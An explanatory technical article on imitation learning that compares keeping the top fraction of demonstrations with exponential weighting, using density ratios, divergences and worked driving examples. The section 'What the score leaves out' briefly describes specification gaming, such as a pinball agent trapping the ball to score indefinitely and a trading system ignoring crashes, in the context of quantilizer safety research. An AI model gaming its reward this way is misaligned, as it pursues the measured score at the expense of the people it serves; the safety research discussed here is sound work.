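# Keeping the Top Fraction of Demonstrations or Weighting Them Exponentially

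## Imitating some demonstrations more than others

In imitation learning, a machine-learning system learns a task from demonstrations, which are recordings of people or other machines doing the task. Demonstrations vary in quality, so it makes sense to learn more from the good ones. One simple way is a hard filter, which keeps the best-scoring fraction of the demonstrations, weights them equally and drops the rest. Another is exponential weighting, which keeps all the demonstrations and gives each a weight that grows exponentially with its score. Both methods modify behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning.

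### Behaviour cloning copies the mixture

Behaviour cloning is supervised training of a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions. A policy is a rule that assigns, in each state (each situation the system can be in), a probability to each possible action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the procedure in four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a model for the policy, choose a loss function, and adjust the model's parameters to make the loss small. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood:

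loss = average over the demonstrated actions of −ln π(action | state)

Here π(action | state) is the probability that the policy gives to what the demonstrator did. The formula has no term for whether the action was good. Suppose that at a certain junction 70% of drivers brake and 30% speed up. A policy that brakes 70% of the time has the lowest possible loss there, 0.61, while a more cautious policy that brakes 99% of the time has a loss of 1.39. So training pushes the policy to take each action as often as the drivers do, including the bad ones. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) similarly derives that standard cloning weights each behaviour in a dataset by its frequency, so common behaviours dominate.

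Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, measured how much of the teachers' quality carries over to their clones on a simulated task in which a robot arm places a square nut on a rod. They trained some clones on 100 demonstrations from experienced operators and others on 100 from inexperienced ones. Within 25 seconds, the clones of the experienced operators succeeded in 55% of trials and the clones of the inexperienced ones in 35%. With 100 seconds allowed, the figures were 57% and 52%, so most of the gap was due to slowness, which the clones had picked up from their teachers. After a single grasp, the inexperienced operators took 1.74 times as long to finish as the experienced ones, and the corresponding ratio for their clones was 1.95.

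The average quality of the demonstrations only roughly predicts how well clones perform. Clones of a set of the same size, with half its demonstrations from each group, succeeded within 100 seconds in 47% of trials, which is worse than clones of either group alone. Pooling different operators seems to hurt performance in itself.

Imitation can also copy specific mistakes. Elon Musk said that no line of code in one version of Tesla's driving software told the car to stop at a stop sign. InsideEVs reported that the software learned by mimicking videos of human driving. If the drivers in the videos tend to roll past stop signs, a car that clones them will tend to do the same. Using careful demonstrators does not fully solve this. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a driving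 model on expert demonstrations from a simulator, which then passed 92.9% of their traffic-rule checks. Training that also rewarded compliance with the rules raised this to 97.6%.

(A low loss does not guarantee good behaviour in use either, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. A small error can take the system into a state that no demonstration covers, where it has nothing to copy. The name for this is covariate shift, and a filter that discards demonstrations may aggravate it by leaving fewer states covered.)

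### Reward, return and advantage

Favouring the good demonstrations requires a score for each, and common choices are the reward, the return and the advantage. A reward is a number for a single step. A return is the sum of the rewards over a whole demonstration (many papers discount later rewards). An advantage is how much better an action is expected to do than the average behaviour in the same state.

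Suppose a driver receives a reward of −1 for every minute on the road, so a 20-minute drive has a return of −20. Halfway through, the driver reaches a junction. From there the ring road takes 10 more minutes on average and the town centre takes 14. The demonstrators choose each route half the time, so the average return from the junction onwards is −12. Taking the ring road has an expected return of −10, which is 2 higher than that average, so its advantage is +2. The advantage of the town centre is −2. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (Grigsby and Qi, 2021) writes the advantage as Q − V, where Q is the expected return after the action and V is the expected return from the state.

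The choice matters because a return reflects both skill and circumstances. A driver who takes every turn correctly at rush hour can get a lower return than a careless driver at midnight, and a clone can't copy the empty road. An advantage removes most of the effect of circumstances because it compares actions within the same state. But recordings don't include advantages, so a second neural network usually has to estimate them. Grigsby and Qi found that these estimates cluster around zero, where noise in the estimator determines whether many actions count as good or bad.

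From here on, "score" covers all of these, as well as any other number by which one ranks or weights demonstrations.

### A weight is a choice of distribution

The smallest change to cloning that uses the score is to multiply each demonstration's term in the loss by a weight:

weighted loss = (1/N) · Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ

N is the number of demonstrations, and lossᵢ is the negative log-likelihood of demonstration i. Weights of 0 and 1 filter the demonstrations. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), describes such a filter at Tesla, where human labellers graded video clips from customers' cars and the company trained its driving network only on clips in which the driver had "handled a situation well". Graded weights are just as easy to use. *TOPReward* (2026) reports experiments on six real robot tasks, with 50 possibly flawed demonstrations for each. Weights based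 on how much each step advanced the task gave better results than plain cloning on all six.

What does weighted training aim at? Write w̄ for the mean weight, then multiply and divide by it:

weighted loss = w̄ · Σ (wᵢ / (N·w̄)) · lossᵢ

The numbers Pᵢ = wᵢ / (N·w̄) are non-negative and add up to one, so they form a probability distribution over the demonstrations. The weighted loss is w̄ times the ordinary cloning loss for demonstrations drawn from P. The factor w̄ doesn't change which policy minimizes the loss, so weighted cloning is equivalent to ordinary cloning with P as the distribution of demonstrations.

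Call the original distribution of behaviour in the demonstrations the base distribution, B. In a dataset where each demonstration counts once, Bᵢ = 1/N, and therefore

Pᵢ / Bᵢ = wᵢ / w̄

The density ratio on the left-hand side is how many times more likely a behaviour is under P than under B. It equals the weight divided by the mean weight.

The argument also works in reverse. For any distribution P that stays within what the demonstrators did, setting each weight to P/B makes P the target of weighted cloning. This is importance sampling. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses it to recover the loss on clean data from a corrupted dataset, and *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) uses it to move from a mixed dataset to an expert's distribution. Every weighting rule is therefore a choice of density ratio, whatever its motivation.

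Doubling all the weights does not change the target. Density ratios average to one under B, so imitating some demonstrations more means imitating others less. A behaviour that B lacks stays at probability zero however large the weights get. If the weights apply to single actions instead of whole drives, the same algebra holds within each state, where the clone's target is the demonstrators' action probabilities multiplied by the weights and rescaled to sum to one.

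A network trained on limited data can miss this target, and the more the weights concentrate on a few demonstrations, the less data it effectively has to learn from. Grigsby and Qi report that in a typical task the estimated advantage is negative for more than half of the dataset, and sometimes for 90% of it. A filter that keeps only positive advantages discards all of that data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises the same objection to keeping only high-return demonstrations and argues for reweighting the whole set instead.

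### Ten drives

Suppose ten drivers each record one trip across a city, and the score is the number of minutes saved against some slow reference time. The scores run from 1 to 10. Under B each drive has probability 0.1. The table gives the weight w and the density ratio P/B of each drive under three rules: keep the top two, weight by exp(s/τ) with temperature τ = 5, and the same with τ = 1. (The lower the temperature, the more the highest scores dominate.)

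| Score | w, top two | P/B, top two | w, τ = 5 | P/B, τ = 5 | w, τ = 1 | P/B, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 7.39 | 2.10 | 22,026 | 6.32 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | 6.05 | 1.72 | 8,103 | 2.33 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 4.95 | 1.41 | 2,981 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 4.06 | 1.15 | 1,097 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 3.32 | 0.94 | 403 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.72 | 0.77 | 148 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.23 | 0.63 | 54.6 | 0.02 |
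| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 | 0.52 | 20.1 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 | 0.42 | 7.39 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 0.35 | 2.72 | 0.0008 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 1 | 3.52 | 1 | 3,484 | 1 |

A drive's probability under P is its density ratio divided by ten. At τ = 1, the fastest drive has 63% of the probability, the next has 23%, and the slowest five together have less than 1%. At τ = 5, the fastest drive is only six times as probable as the slowest. The average score is 5.5 under B, 7.05 at τ = 5, 9.42 at τ = 1, and 9.5 for the top two drives alone.

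### How far P is from B

A column of density ratios is unwieldy, and it helps to have one number for how far P has moved from B. The trouble is that there are many such numbers. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, the average under P of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(P‖B) = Σ Pᵢ · ln(Pᵢ / Bᵢ)

If the filter keeps the top two drives, each has a density ratio of 5, so the KL divergence is ln 5 = 1.61. Drives with probability zero contribute nothing. With a uniform base, a divergence of D corresponds to an even choice among 10·exp(−D) of the ten drives. This gives two drives for the filter, about 2.8 for exponential weights at τ = 1, and 8.6 at τ = 5. The reverse divergence, KL(B‖P), would be infinite for the filter, because P gives probability zero to drives that B contains.

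KL averages logarithms, which tames large density ratios. The Rényi divergences are a family that lets one choose how much taming to do, through an order α:

D_α(P‖B) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ Pᵢ^α · Bᵢ^(1−α)

As α approaches 1 this becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of the average density ratio under P. As α grows without limit, only the largest ratio counts, and the result is the max-divergence:

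D_∞(P‖B) = ln max(Pᵢ / Bᵢ)

On the ten drives the values are:

| | Top two | τ = 5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (order 1) | 1.61 | 0.15 | 1.26 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 1.61 | 0.27 | 1.53 |
| Max-divergence | 1.61 | 0.74 | 1.84 |

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that the value never falls as the order rises, and the exponential columns climb accordingly. The flat column is an instance of another of their results: if P is just B restricted to some set, then every order gives the same value, minus the logarithm of the set's probability under B. Here that is −ln 0.2.

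### What the score leaves out

So far a high score has meant a good drive. But the score here is minutes saved, and one way to save a minute is to run a red light. A hidden cost is a non-negative harm c that the score does not measure, and weighting changes its expected value through the density ratio:

expected cost under P = average under B of (P/B) · c

If the fastest driver ran one red light and nobody else ran any, the demonstrations contain 0.1 red-light violations per drive. Keeping the top two raises this to 0.5, while exponential weighting raises it to 0.21 at τ = 5 and 0.63 at τ = 1. If the driver with a score of 9 ran the light instead, keeping the top two still gives 0.5, but τ = 1 gives only 0.23. If it was the driver with a score of 3, all three rules reduce the violations. The damage therefore depends on where in the ranking the unwanted behavior occurs, which we don't know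 if we haven't measured that behavior.

AI safety researchers studied the hard filter with this problem in mind. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, an agent that samples from the top fraction of a base distribution. Its example is a system that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits performance into an explicit reward, which the system receives, and an implicit reward, which it does not. One test case is a pinball player that traps the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely. When the implicit reward is never positive, it is a hidden cost with the sign reversed.

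For the ten drives discussed earlier, keeping the top two and weighting exponentially at τ = 1 give almost the same average score, 9.5 and 9.42. Exponential weighting stays closer to the demonstrations by KL divergence, while keeping the top two stays closer by max-divergence. Which method copies more running of red lights depends on which drivers ran them. This leaves open what shape the weights should have and what standard to use in choosing it.

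## Keeping only the top fraction

An exact definition of keeping the best-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations needs a rule for those at the cut-off. A fifth of ten drives is two, but a quarter is two and a half, and two drives can also have the same score at the cut-off.

### The demonstration on the line

The threshold m is the lowest score in the data for which the behaviour scoring strictly above it makes up no more than q of the base distribution. The density ratio P/B is then:

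- 1/q where s > m
- (q − B(s > m)) / (q · B(s = m)) where s = m
- 0 where s < m

Here B(s > m) is the probability under B of a score above the threshold m. Demonstrations scoring above m have the full density ratio of 1/q, and the remaining probability goes to those scoring exactly m. Keeping a quarter of the ten drives means q = 0.25, which puts the threshold at 8. The drives scoring 10 and 9 each have a density ratio of 4, and so 40% of the probability. The drive scoring 8 has the other 20%.

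Now suppose two drives score 8. Carey puts tied demonstrations in an arbitrary order, so one of the two gets the whole 20%. The definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the 20% in proportion to the base distribution, which gives each drive 10%. The expected score is the same either way.

Ties matter more when the score is coarse. If it only records success or failure, and 60% of the demonstrations succeed, then breaking ties arbitrarily with q = 0.2 keeps a third of the successes and drops the rest, even though they all have the same score. Dividing the probability equally among the tied demonstrations keeps every success at a density ratio of 1.67, so the filter amounts to imitating all the successes.

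At q = 1 the filter keeps everything, and the result is plain imitation. As q approaches 0, only the best behaviour in the data is left. For the ten drives this happens once q reaches 0.1, where the fastest drive has all the probability and a density ratio of 10, and lowering q further has no effect.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is this filter in its ideal form: it samples actions from the top fraction q of B, ranked by expected utility. As MIRI explains, the base distribution might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. One could run a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by drawing 1,000 actions from B, sorting them and picking one of the best ten at random. (Always picking the first would be best-of-N.)

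MIRI presents quantilization as a way to formalize satisficing, or settling for any action that is good enough. A well-known weakness of plain satisficing is that it doesn't determine which good-enough action the agent takes, and one way to get a good-enough result is to build another agent that maximizes. A quantilizer has to choose among the good-enough actions in the same proportions as B. If people hardly ever build maximizers, a quantilizer based on their behaviour will seldom build one either, though it could do so up to 1/q times as often as they do.

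Carey applied the idea to imitation by ranking demonstrations by an explicit reward and training a network to copy the top ones. He notes that a trained system falls short of the ideal because it has only a sample of demonstrations instead of the base distribution, and because the network only approximates the filtered distribution.

### The highest average score under a cap

The hard filter gives the best demonstration the same weight as the second best. It still has the highest expected score of any distribution that makes no behaviour more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the demonstrations.

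To see why, take any distribution P with Pᵢ ≤ Bᵢ/q for every behaviour i. Suppose that P gives some probability to behaviour i while a higher-scoring behaviour j is still below its cap. Move a small amount ε of probability from i to j. The probabilities still sum to one, j still respects its cap if ε is small enough, and the expected score has gone up by

ε · (sⱼ − sᵢ) > 0

So P was not the best distribution available. The best one allows no such exchange, so if it gives a behaviour any probability, every behaviour with a higher score is already at its cap. It must therefore have the form of the hard filter, with every behaviour above some threshold score at its cap, every behaviour below the threshold at zero, and the remaining probability on behaviours exactly at the threshold.

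The exchange argument assumes that a best distribution exists, which is safe for a finite dataset. A direct comparison avoids the assumption. Write H for the hard filter and P for any other distribution under the cap. Since both sum to one, subtracting the threshold m from every score leaves the difference between their averages unchanged:

expected score under H − expected score under P = Σ (Hᵢ − Pᵢ) · (sᵢ − m)

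Above the line, Hᵢ is at the cap, so neither factor is negative. Below it, Hᵢ is zero, so neither factor is positive. Every product is therefore zero or more, so H does at least as well as P.

For the ten drives, exponential weighting at τ = 5 gives an average score of 7.05, and its largest density ratio is 2.10. A hard filter with the same largest ratio has q = 0.477. It keeps the top four drives in full and part of the fifth, and its average score is 8.10. The exponential rule scores lower because it gives probability to slow drives while faster ones are still below the 2.10 cap.

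Mathematicians call the general result the bathtub principle. *On the steady axisymmetric vortex rings for 3-D incompressible Euler flows* (2020) proves a variant for weights between 0 and 1 with a limit on their total, and notes that the solution can vary only at the threshold. So the only choice left is how to break ties.

The same problem appears in finance. The conditional value-at-risk of an investment is its average loss over, say, the worst 5% of outcomes. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) writes it as the largest average loss obtainable by reweighting the outcomes under a cap, which is the problem above with losses in place of scores. It also gives a second formula, which in the notation used here is

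expected score under H = minimum over x of [ x + (1/q) · average under B of max(s − x, 0) ]

For the top two drives, x = 8 gives 8 + 5 · 0.3 = 9.5, as it should. Every other x gives 9.5 or more, so any single x gives an upper limit on what reweighting can achieve under the cap.

The post *when to use quantilization* credits the optimality result to Taylor. A cap is useful because it also ensures that any hidden cost grows by at most a factor of 1/q. Limiting the KL divergence instead leads to a different rule.

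### Only the ranking matters

The filter uses the scores only to determine which drives are above, on or below the line, so any change that preserves the order of the scores leaves P unchanged. If we convert minutes to seconds, square the ten scores, or add a thousand to the highest, the same two drives still get half the probability each.

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) builds a family of search algorithms around this property. These algorithms draw candidate solutions, replace each candidate's score with a weight based only on its rank, and shift their sampling towards the better candidates. A typical choice is to give weight only to a fixed top fraction. The paper criticizes expected scores because extreme values can dominate them and stretching the scale changes them.

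When selection is by rank, progress can be measured by the score at the cut-off. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (2012) studies algorithms including PBIL, which searches over strings of bits. With unlimited samples and a filter that keeps the top fraction q, each step improves this score or leaves it unchanged. The average score can still get worse, because the candidates below the cut-off may get worse.

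The invariance applies to the number being ranked, not to the quantities used to compute it. Suppose one demonstration has rewards of 3 and 3, and another has 5 and 0. Their returns are 6 and 5, so the first ranks higher. Squaring each reward before adding makes the returns 18 and 25, which reverses the order. The same can happen with a quantilizer, because stretching the utilities unevenly before averaging over uncertain outcomes can change which action has the higher expected utility.

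The filter ignores the size of the scores, which helps when they are unreliable. If a faulty clock records 10,000 minutes saved for the fastest drive, the filter still gives that drive half the probability, while unclipped exponential weighting at τ = 5 would give it almost all. This only protects against errors that preserve the order of the drives. If a fault moves the slowest drive to the top, the filter gives it a density ratio of 5.

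However, the filter can't give extra weight to a demonstration that is far better than the rest. If the top two drives saved 100 minutes and 9 minutes, and the filter kept only those two, the clone would learn equally from both. It would learn nothing from a third drive that saved 8.99 minutes. Small errors in the score can therefore change whether a drive near the cutoff is kept, but they have no effect elsewhere. To favour the 100-minute drive, one has to lower q until the 9-minute drive starts to drop out.

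The filter also keeps the same fraction when all the scores are nearly equal. If the ten drives differ by only a few seconds, keeping the top two discards 80% of the data for almost no gain. *when to use quantilization* makes the related point that when scores are flat, moving away from the demonstrations may do harm and has no benefit, so it is better to imitate all of them.

### What else goes by the name of filtering

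Papers use the word "filter" for several rules, and only some of them fix the density ratio in advance.

The simplest method ranks whole demonstrations by return and clones a fixed top percentage. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) call this %BC and use it as a baseline in *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*. %BC is the hard filter defined above, so the ratio for whole demonstrations is 1/q regardless of the data.

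The ratio for a single action can be much larger than 1/q. Suppose 50 of 100 drives pass a certain junction, and only one of those turns left. If the best 20 drives are kept, and the one that turns left is the only kept drive that passes the junction, the clone learns to turn left there every time. That is 50 times as often as the original drivers did, even though 1/q is 5. Only one of the 20 kept drives includes that left turn, but the clone may reach the junction more often than the kept drivers did.

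Other filters rank individual actions. BAIL, as Grigsby and Qi describe it, keeps actions whose estimated advantage is larger than some number x, or larger than that of x% of all samples. Only the percentage fixes what fraction of the whole dataset is kept, since the number of actions above a fixed threshold depends on the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues add that BAIL may exclude every data point in some states, so the cloned policy has no actions to imitate there.

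A third common filter keeps every action with a positive advantage, meaning every action whose value is above the average for its state. Almost any share of the actions can be above the average, so the user doesn't control how many the filter keeps. Suppose 99% of drivers take the usual road from a junction and 1% take a shortcut that saves an hour. The shortcut pulls the average slightly above the value of the usual road, so the filter keeps only the shortcut, with a density ratio of 100. If the 1% drive into a dead end instead, the average falls slightly below the value of the usual road, so the filter keeps the other 99% and the ratio is 1.01. This filter isn't invariant to stretching either, since stretching the values can move the average past some of them.

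Grigsby and Qi measure advantage against the policy in training, not against the demonstrators, so the cutoff can move as the policy improves, and the kept fraction can change with it. In their experiments, the advantage estimates took a few thousand training steps to adapt to the scale of the rewards and then changed little, and the filter settled early on a small share of the data. They had thought that it might keep most of the data at first and remove more later. The filter removed half to nine tenths of the actions, and the kept ones had an average density ratio between 2 and 10, depending on the task.

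Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning, or QFIL, was designed to make that share a choice. For each state in the dataset it works as follows:

1. Draw a number of actions (100 in the paper's experiments) from a network that imitates the demonstrators.
2. Estimate the expected return of each with a second network.
3. Find the value that separates the top fraction q of these estimates from the rest.
4. Keep the recorded action if its own estimate is above that value.

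The method then uses ordinary behaviour cloning on the kept actions. In effect, this applies the hard filter separately in each state, and the ideal policy has a density ratio of 1/q for every kept action. In the paper, τ denotes 1 − q and is not a temperature.

That ratio is exact only if the estimated quantile is exact, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues assume in their analysis and acknowledge is a strong assumption. The values must also vary continuously. At a junction with two routes, each taken half the time, a filter with q = 0.1 can't isolate the top tenth. If it keeps values at or above the threshold, it keeps the better route, at a ratio of 2. If it keeps only values strictly above the threshold, it keeps neither route. The paper uses both versions, which makes little difference for the continuous actions in its experiments.

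The authors like q as a setting because it is easy to interpret (q = 0.1 keeps about a tenth of the data) and practitioners often have some idea how much data cloning needs. A smaller q brings the target closer to the best actions but leaves fewer examples to learn it from. If estimation errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, the main error term in their guarantee grows as 1/q^1.5, so going from q = 0.5 to q = 0.05 makes it about 32 times as large. They consider the bound too pessimistic, but the best q depended on the size of the dataset in a small synthetic test. They also prefer dropping actions to giving them small weights, citing evidence that importance weights have little effect in large, flexible networks.

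QFIL can repeat its steps, updating the value estimates as the policy improves. Every round takes the quantile over the demonstrators' actions, so the ratio to B stays at 1/q. If each round instead filtered the previous round's output, two rounds at q = 0.1 would leave the top 1%.

Limiting the ratio in each state is looser than applying the same limit to whole demonstrations, because the ratios multiply across states. With q = 0.2, filtering in each state can make a particular turn at one junction up to 5 times as likely, and a particular sequence of turns at three junctions up to 125 times as likely. Filtering whole drives with the same q makes any complete drive at most 5 times as likely, however many junctions it passes.

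## Weighting by the exponential of reward or advantage

The hard filter gives the highest expected score when the density ratio is capped. Exponential weighting solves a related problem that replaces the cap with a penalty for any departure from the demonstrations.

### A price on divergence

Suppose we want a high expected score and pay τ for each unit of KL divergence from the base distribution:

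objective = expected score under P − τ · KL(P‖B)

The distribution that maximizes this is the exponential tilt, which is what exponential weighting produces:

P*ᵢ = Bᵢ · exp(sᵢ/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ Bᵢ · exp(sᵢ/τ)

Z is the mean weight under B. To see why the tilt is the maximizer, take the logarithm of its density ratio,

ln(P*ᵢ/Bᵢ) = sᵢ/τ − ln Z

and solve for the score:

sᵢ = τ · ln Z + τ · ln(P*ᵢ/Bᵢ)

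Now put this into the objective for an arbitrary distribution P:

objective = τ · ln Z + τ · Σ Pᵢ · [ln(P*ᵢ/Bᵢ) − ln(Pᵢ/Bᵢ)]

Inside the brackets Bᵢ cancels and leaves ln(P*ᵢ/Pᵢ), whose average under P is −KL(P‖P*). So

objective = τ · ln Z − τ · KL(P‖P*)

The first term doesn't depend on P. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and is zero only if P and P* are the same distribution. The tilt is therefore the only maximizer, and the highest value of the objective is τ · ln Z. (A finite dataset always has a finite Z. With unbounded scores Z can be infinite, and then there is no tilt.)

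For the ten drives at τ = 5, Z is 3.52 and the maximum is 5 · ln 3.52 = 6.29, which is the tilt's average score of 7.05 minus a divergence penalty of 0.76. Plain imitation has no penalty and gets 5.5. The filter that keeps the top two drives gets 9.5 − 5 · 1.61 = 1.45, much worse than plain imitation. At τ = 1, the tilt gets 8.16 and the filter gets 7.89.

An exchange argument like the one for the filter explains why exponential weighting never drops a demonstration. Moving a small amount ε of probability from behaviour i to behaviour j changes the objective by about

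ε · [(sⱼ − τ · ln(Pⱼ/Bⱼ)) − (sᵢ − τ · ln(Pᵢ/Bᵢ))]

At the optimum this is zero for every pair, so each extra point of score multiplies the density ratio by exp(1/τ). If Pⱼ is close to zero, −ln(Pⱼ/Bⱼ) is very large, so giving j a little more probability improves the objective, however low j's score is.

The result is standard, but its notation varies between papers. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses β for 1/τ, while *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) uses β for τ itself. A large β therefore means a strong tilt in the first paper and a weak one in the second.

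### From a limit to a temperature

Another way to pose the problem is to fix the largest acceptable divergence ε and maximize the expected score within it. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, take this route. The usual method for such problems attaches a multiplier τ to the constraint and maximizes

expected score under P + τ · (ε − KL(P‖B))

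For a fixed τ the term τ · ε is constant, so this is the earlier objective again and the tilt maximizes it. It remains to find the τ at which the tilt's divergence is exactly ε. That tilt solves the constrained problem, because any P within the limit satisfies

expected score under P ≤ τ · ln Z + τ · KL(P‖B) ≤ τ · ln Z + τ · ε

and the tilt turns both inequalities into equalities.

If we limit the KL divergence to 1 for the ten drives, the temperature is about 1.33 and the average score is 9.11. A limit of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 or more has no effect, because even putting all the probability on the fastest drive stays within it.

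The same inequality gives a way to compute τ. Its right-hand side is an upper limit on the achievable score at every temperature, so the tightest limit comes from the τ that minimizes τ · ln Z + τ · ε. The slope of this expression in τ is ε minus the tilt's divergence, so it is zero exactly when the divergence equals ε. Relative entropy policy search (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) sets its temperature by minimizing a similar expression in each round of learning.

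Fixing ε makes the units of the score irrelevant. Converting minutes to seconds multiplies the solved-for τ by 60 and leaves P unchanged. Most later methods gave up this advantage and fixed τ by hand. In *AWAC* (advantage weighted actor critic), Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) derive their weights from a limit on the KL divergence but set the multiplier by hand, using 0.3 for simulated robot hands and 1.0 for simulated walking and running. They write that adapting the multiplier would require the demonstrators' action probabilities, and they list the difficulty of choosing the limit among the method's weaknesses.

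That difficulty arises only when weighting single actions. For whole demonstrations, the divergence of a weighted dataset is Σ Pᵢ · ln(N · Pᵢ), which can be computed from the weights alone. For single actions, a dataset with continuous states usually contains each state once, with one action, which isn't enough to compute a divergence.

A single temperature corresponds to a limit on the average divergence over the states in the data, not to the same limit in every state, although Nair and colleagues write the limit state by state. For example, suppose the demonstrators choose between two actions equally often and τ = 1. If the actions differ by 1 in value, the tilt's divergence in that state is 0.11. If they differ by 4, it is 0.60.

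### Fitting a policy to the tilt

With weights of exp(s/τ), weighted cloning trains a policy towards the tilt. Nair and colleagues arrive at the loss from the other end. They start from the tilted target and look for the policy π that minimizes KL(target‖π), averaged over states. The only part of this that depends on the policy is the average of −ln π(action | state) under the target. Rewriting that as an average over the demonstrators' actions gives

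average under B of [exp(A/τ) / Z(state)] · [−ln π(action | state)]

where A is the advantage. This is the cloning loss with exponential weights. Computing it takes recorded actions and their scores, and no samples from the tilt.

Using the reverse divergence, KL(π‖target), would require drawing actions from the policy and estimating how likely the demonstrators were to take them. That needs a second network that models the demonstrators. In a test on a simulated running robot, Nair and colleagues found that such a model fit the data increasingly poorly as the robot added new experience to the dataset.

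Weighted cloning is easy because it minimizes KL(target‖π), but this direction causes trouble when the policy is too simple to match the target. The divergence is large wherever the target has probability and the policy has almost none, so a simple policy spreads out to cover all the target's actions. Suppose that half of the highly weighted drivers pass an obstacle on the left, with steering −1, and half on the right, with steering +1. If the policy can only output a bell curve, the best fit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its most likely action is to drive straight into the obstacle, which none of the drivers did. Neither the proof that the tilt is optimal nor any limit on the tilt's density ratio applies to this fitted policy.

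The other problem is that exponential weighting magnifies errors in the score. Overestimating a score by δ multiplies its weight by exp(δ/τ). At τ = 0.3, an overestimate of 1 multiplies the weight by 28, while an underestimate of 1 divides it by 28. The overestimate adds more weight than the underestimate removes, so the errors don't cancel out on average. At this temperature, if the estimates for an action are normally distributed around the true score with a standard deviation of 0.5, the action's average weight is about four times what it should be. Exponential weights therefore favour actions with unreliable estimates, and do so more at lower temperatures.

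One can apply the weights by sampling instead of multiplying them into the loss. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a garment-folding robot system that won the simulation round of a competition. Its training loop loads each video frame with a probability proportional to the exponential of its clipped advantage, then applies an unweighted loss. The expected result is the same, but the computer spends almost no time on frames with very small weights. The same network also predicts quantities such as the chance of success, and those predictions have to describe the original data, so Larchenko weighted their losses to undo the effect of the sampling.

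### Returns reward luck

Reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007, is the oldest of the exponential methods. As *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) presents it, each iteration runs the current policy, weights each action by the exponential of its return divided by the temperature, and trains the policy to imitate the actions using those weights.

Each round then reweights the previous policy instead of a fixed set of demonstrations, so the tilts compound. If every round matches its target distribution exactly, k rounds at temperature τ are equivalent to one round at τ/k. On the ten drives, five rounds of the mild tilt at τ = 5 would produce the sharp tilt at τ = 1.

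A return is also a single outcome, and weighting by its exponential favours risky actions. Suppose one route always saves 5 minutes, while another saves either 0 or 10 with equal probability, so both save 5 on average. At τ = 1, a drive on the steady route has a weight of 148. A drive on the risky route has a weight of 1 or 22,026, which averages to about 11,000, so the clone learns to prefer the risky route. Using the expected return after the action, Q, in the exponent instead of the observed return avoids this.

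### Two states

Weighting by Q removes the effect of luck, but it leaves a problem that appears only when there is more than one state. Suppose the two actions in one state have values of 0 and 1, and the two in another have values of 10 and 11. The demonstrators visit both states equally often and choose each action half the time. The table gives the weights at τ = 1, first by value and then by advantage.

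| State | Q | exp(Q) | Share of total weight | A | exp(A) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.001% | −0.5 | 0.61 | 13% |
| First | 1 | 2.72 | 0.003% | +0.5 | 1.65 | 37% |
| Second | 10 | 22,026 | 27% | −0.5 | 0.61 | 13% |
| Second | 11 | 59,874 | 73% | +0.5 | 1.65 | 37% |

Under either rule, the better action in each state gets 73% of that state's weight, which is the correct target at τ = 1. But weighting by value gives the first state less than 0.005% of the total weight. A network with unlimited capacity and training time would still learn both states, but a real one learns almost nothing about the first because examples from the second count 22,026 times as much.

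Weighting by value goes wrong because it solves a problem in which P can choose the state as well as the action. In that problem it makes sense to spend all one's time in the second state, but a driver at one junction can't decide to be at another. Relative entropy policy search deals with this by requiring the state frequencies to be ones that the policy can produce. The multipliers of this constraint act as a value for each state, and the exponent subtracts them.

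A simpler repair is to subtract some baseline b that depends only on the state. Since

exp((Q − b)/τ) = exp(Q/τ) · exp(−b/τ)

and the last factor is the same for every action in a state, the baseline has no effect on the target within the state. It only changes how much the state counts. If b is the average value of the state, the exponent is the advantage, and in the table each state gets half the weight.

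### MARWIL, AWR and AWAC

Later methods weight by advantage but estimate it differently. According to Grigsby and Qi, the first of the deep-learning era was MARWIL (monotonic advantage re-weighted imitation learning), from 2018. It estimates an action's advantage as the return that followed in the recording, minus a network's estimate of the average return from that state. Its tests included robot soccer and online battle games.

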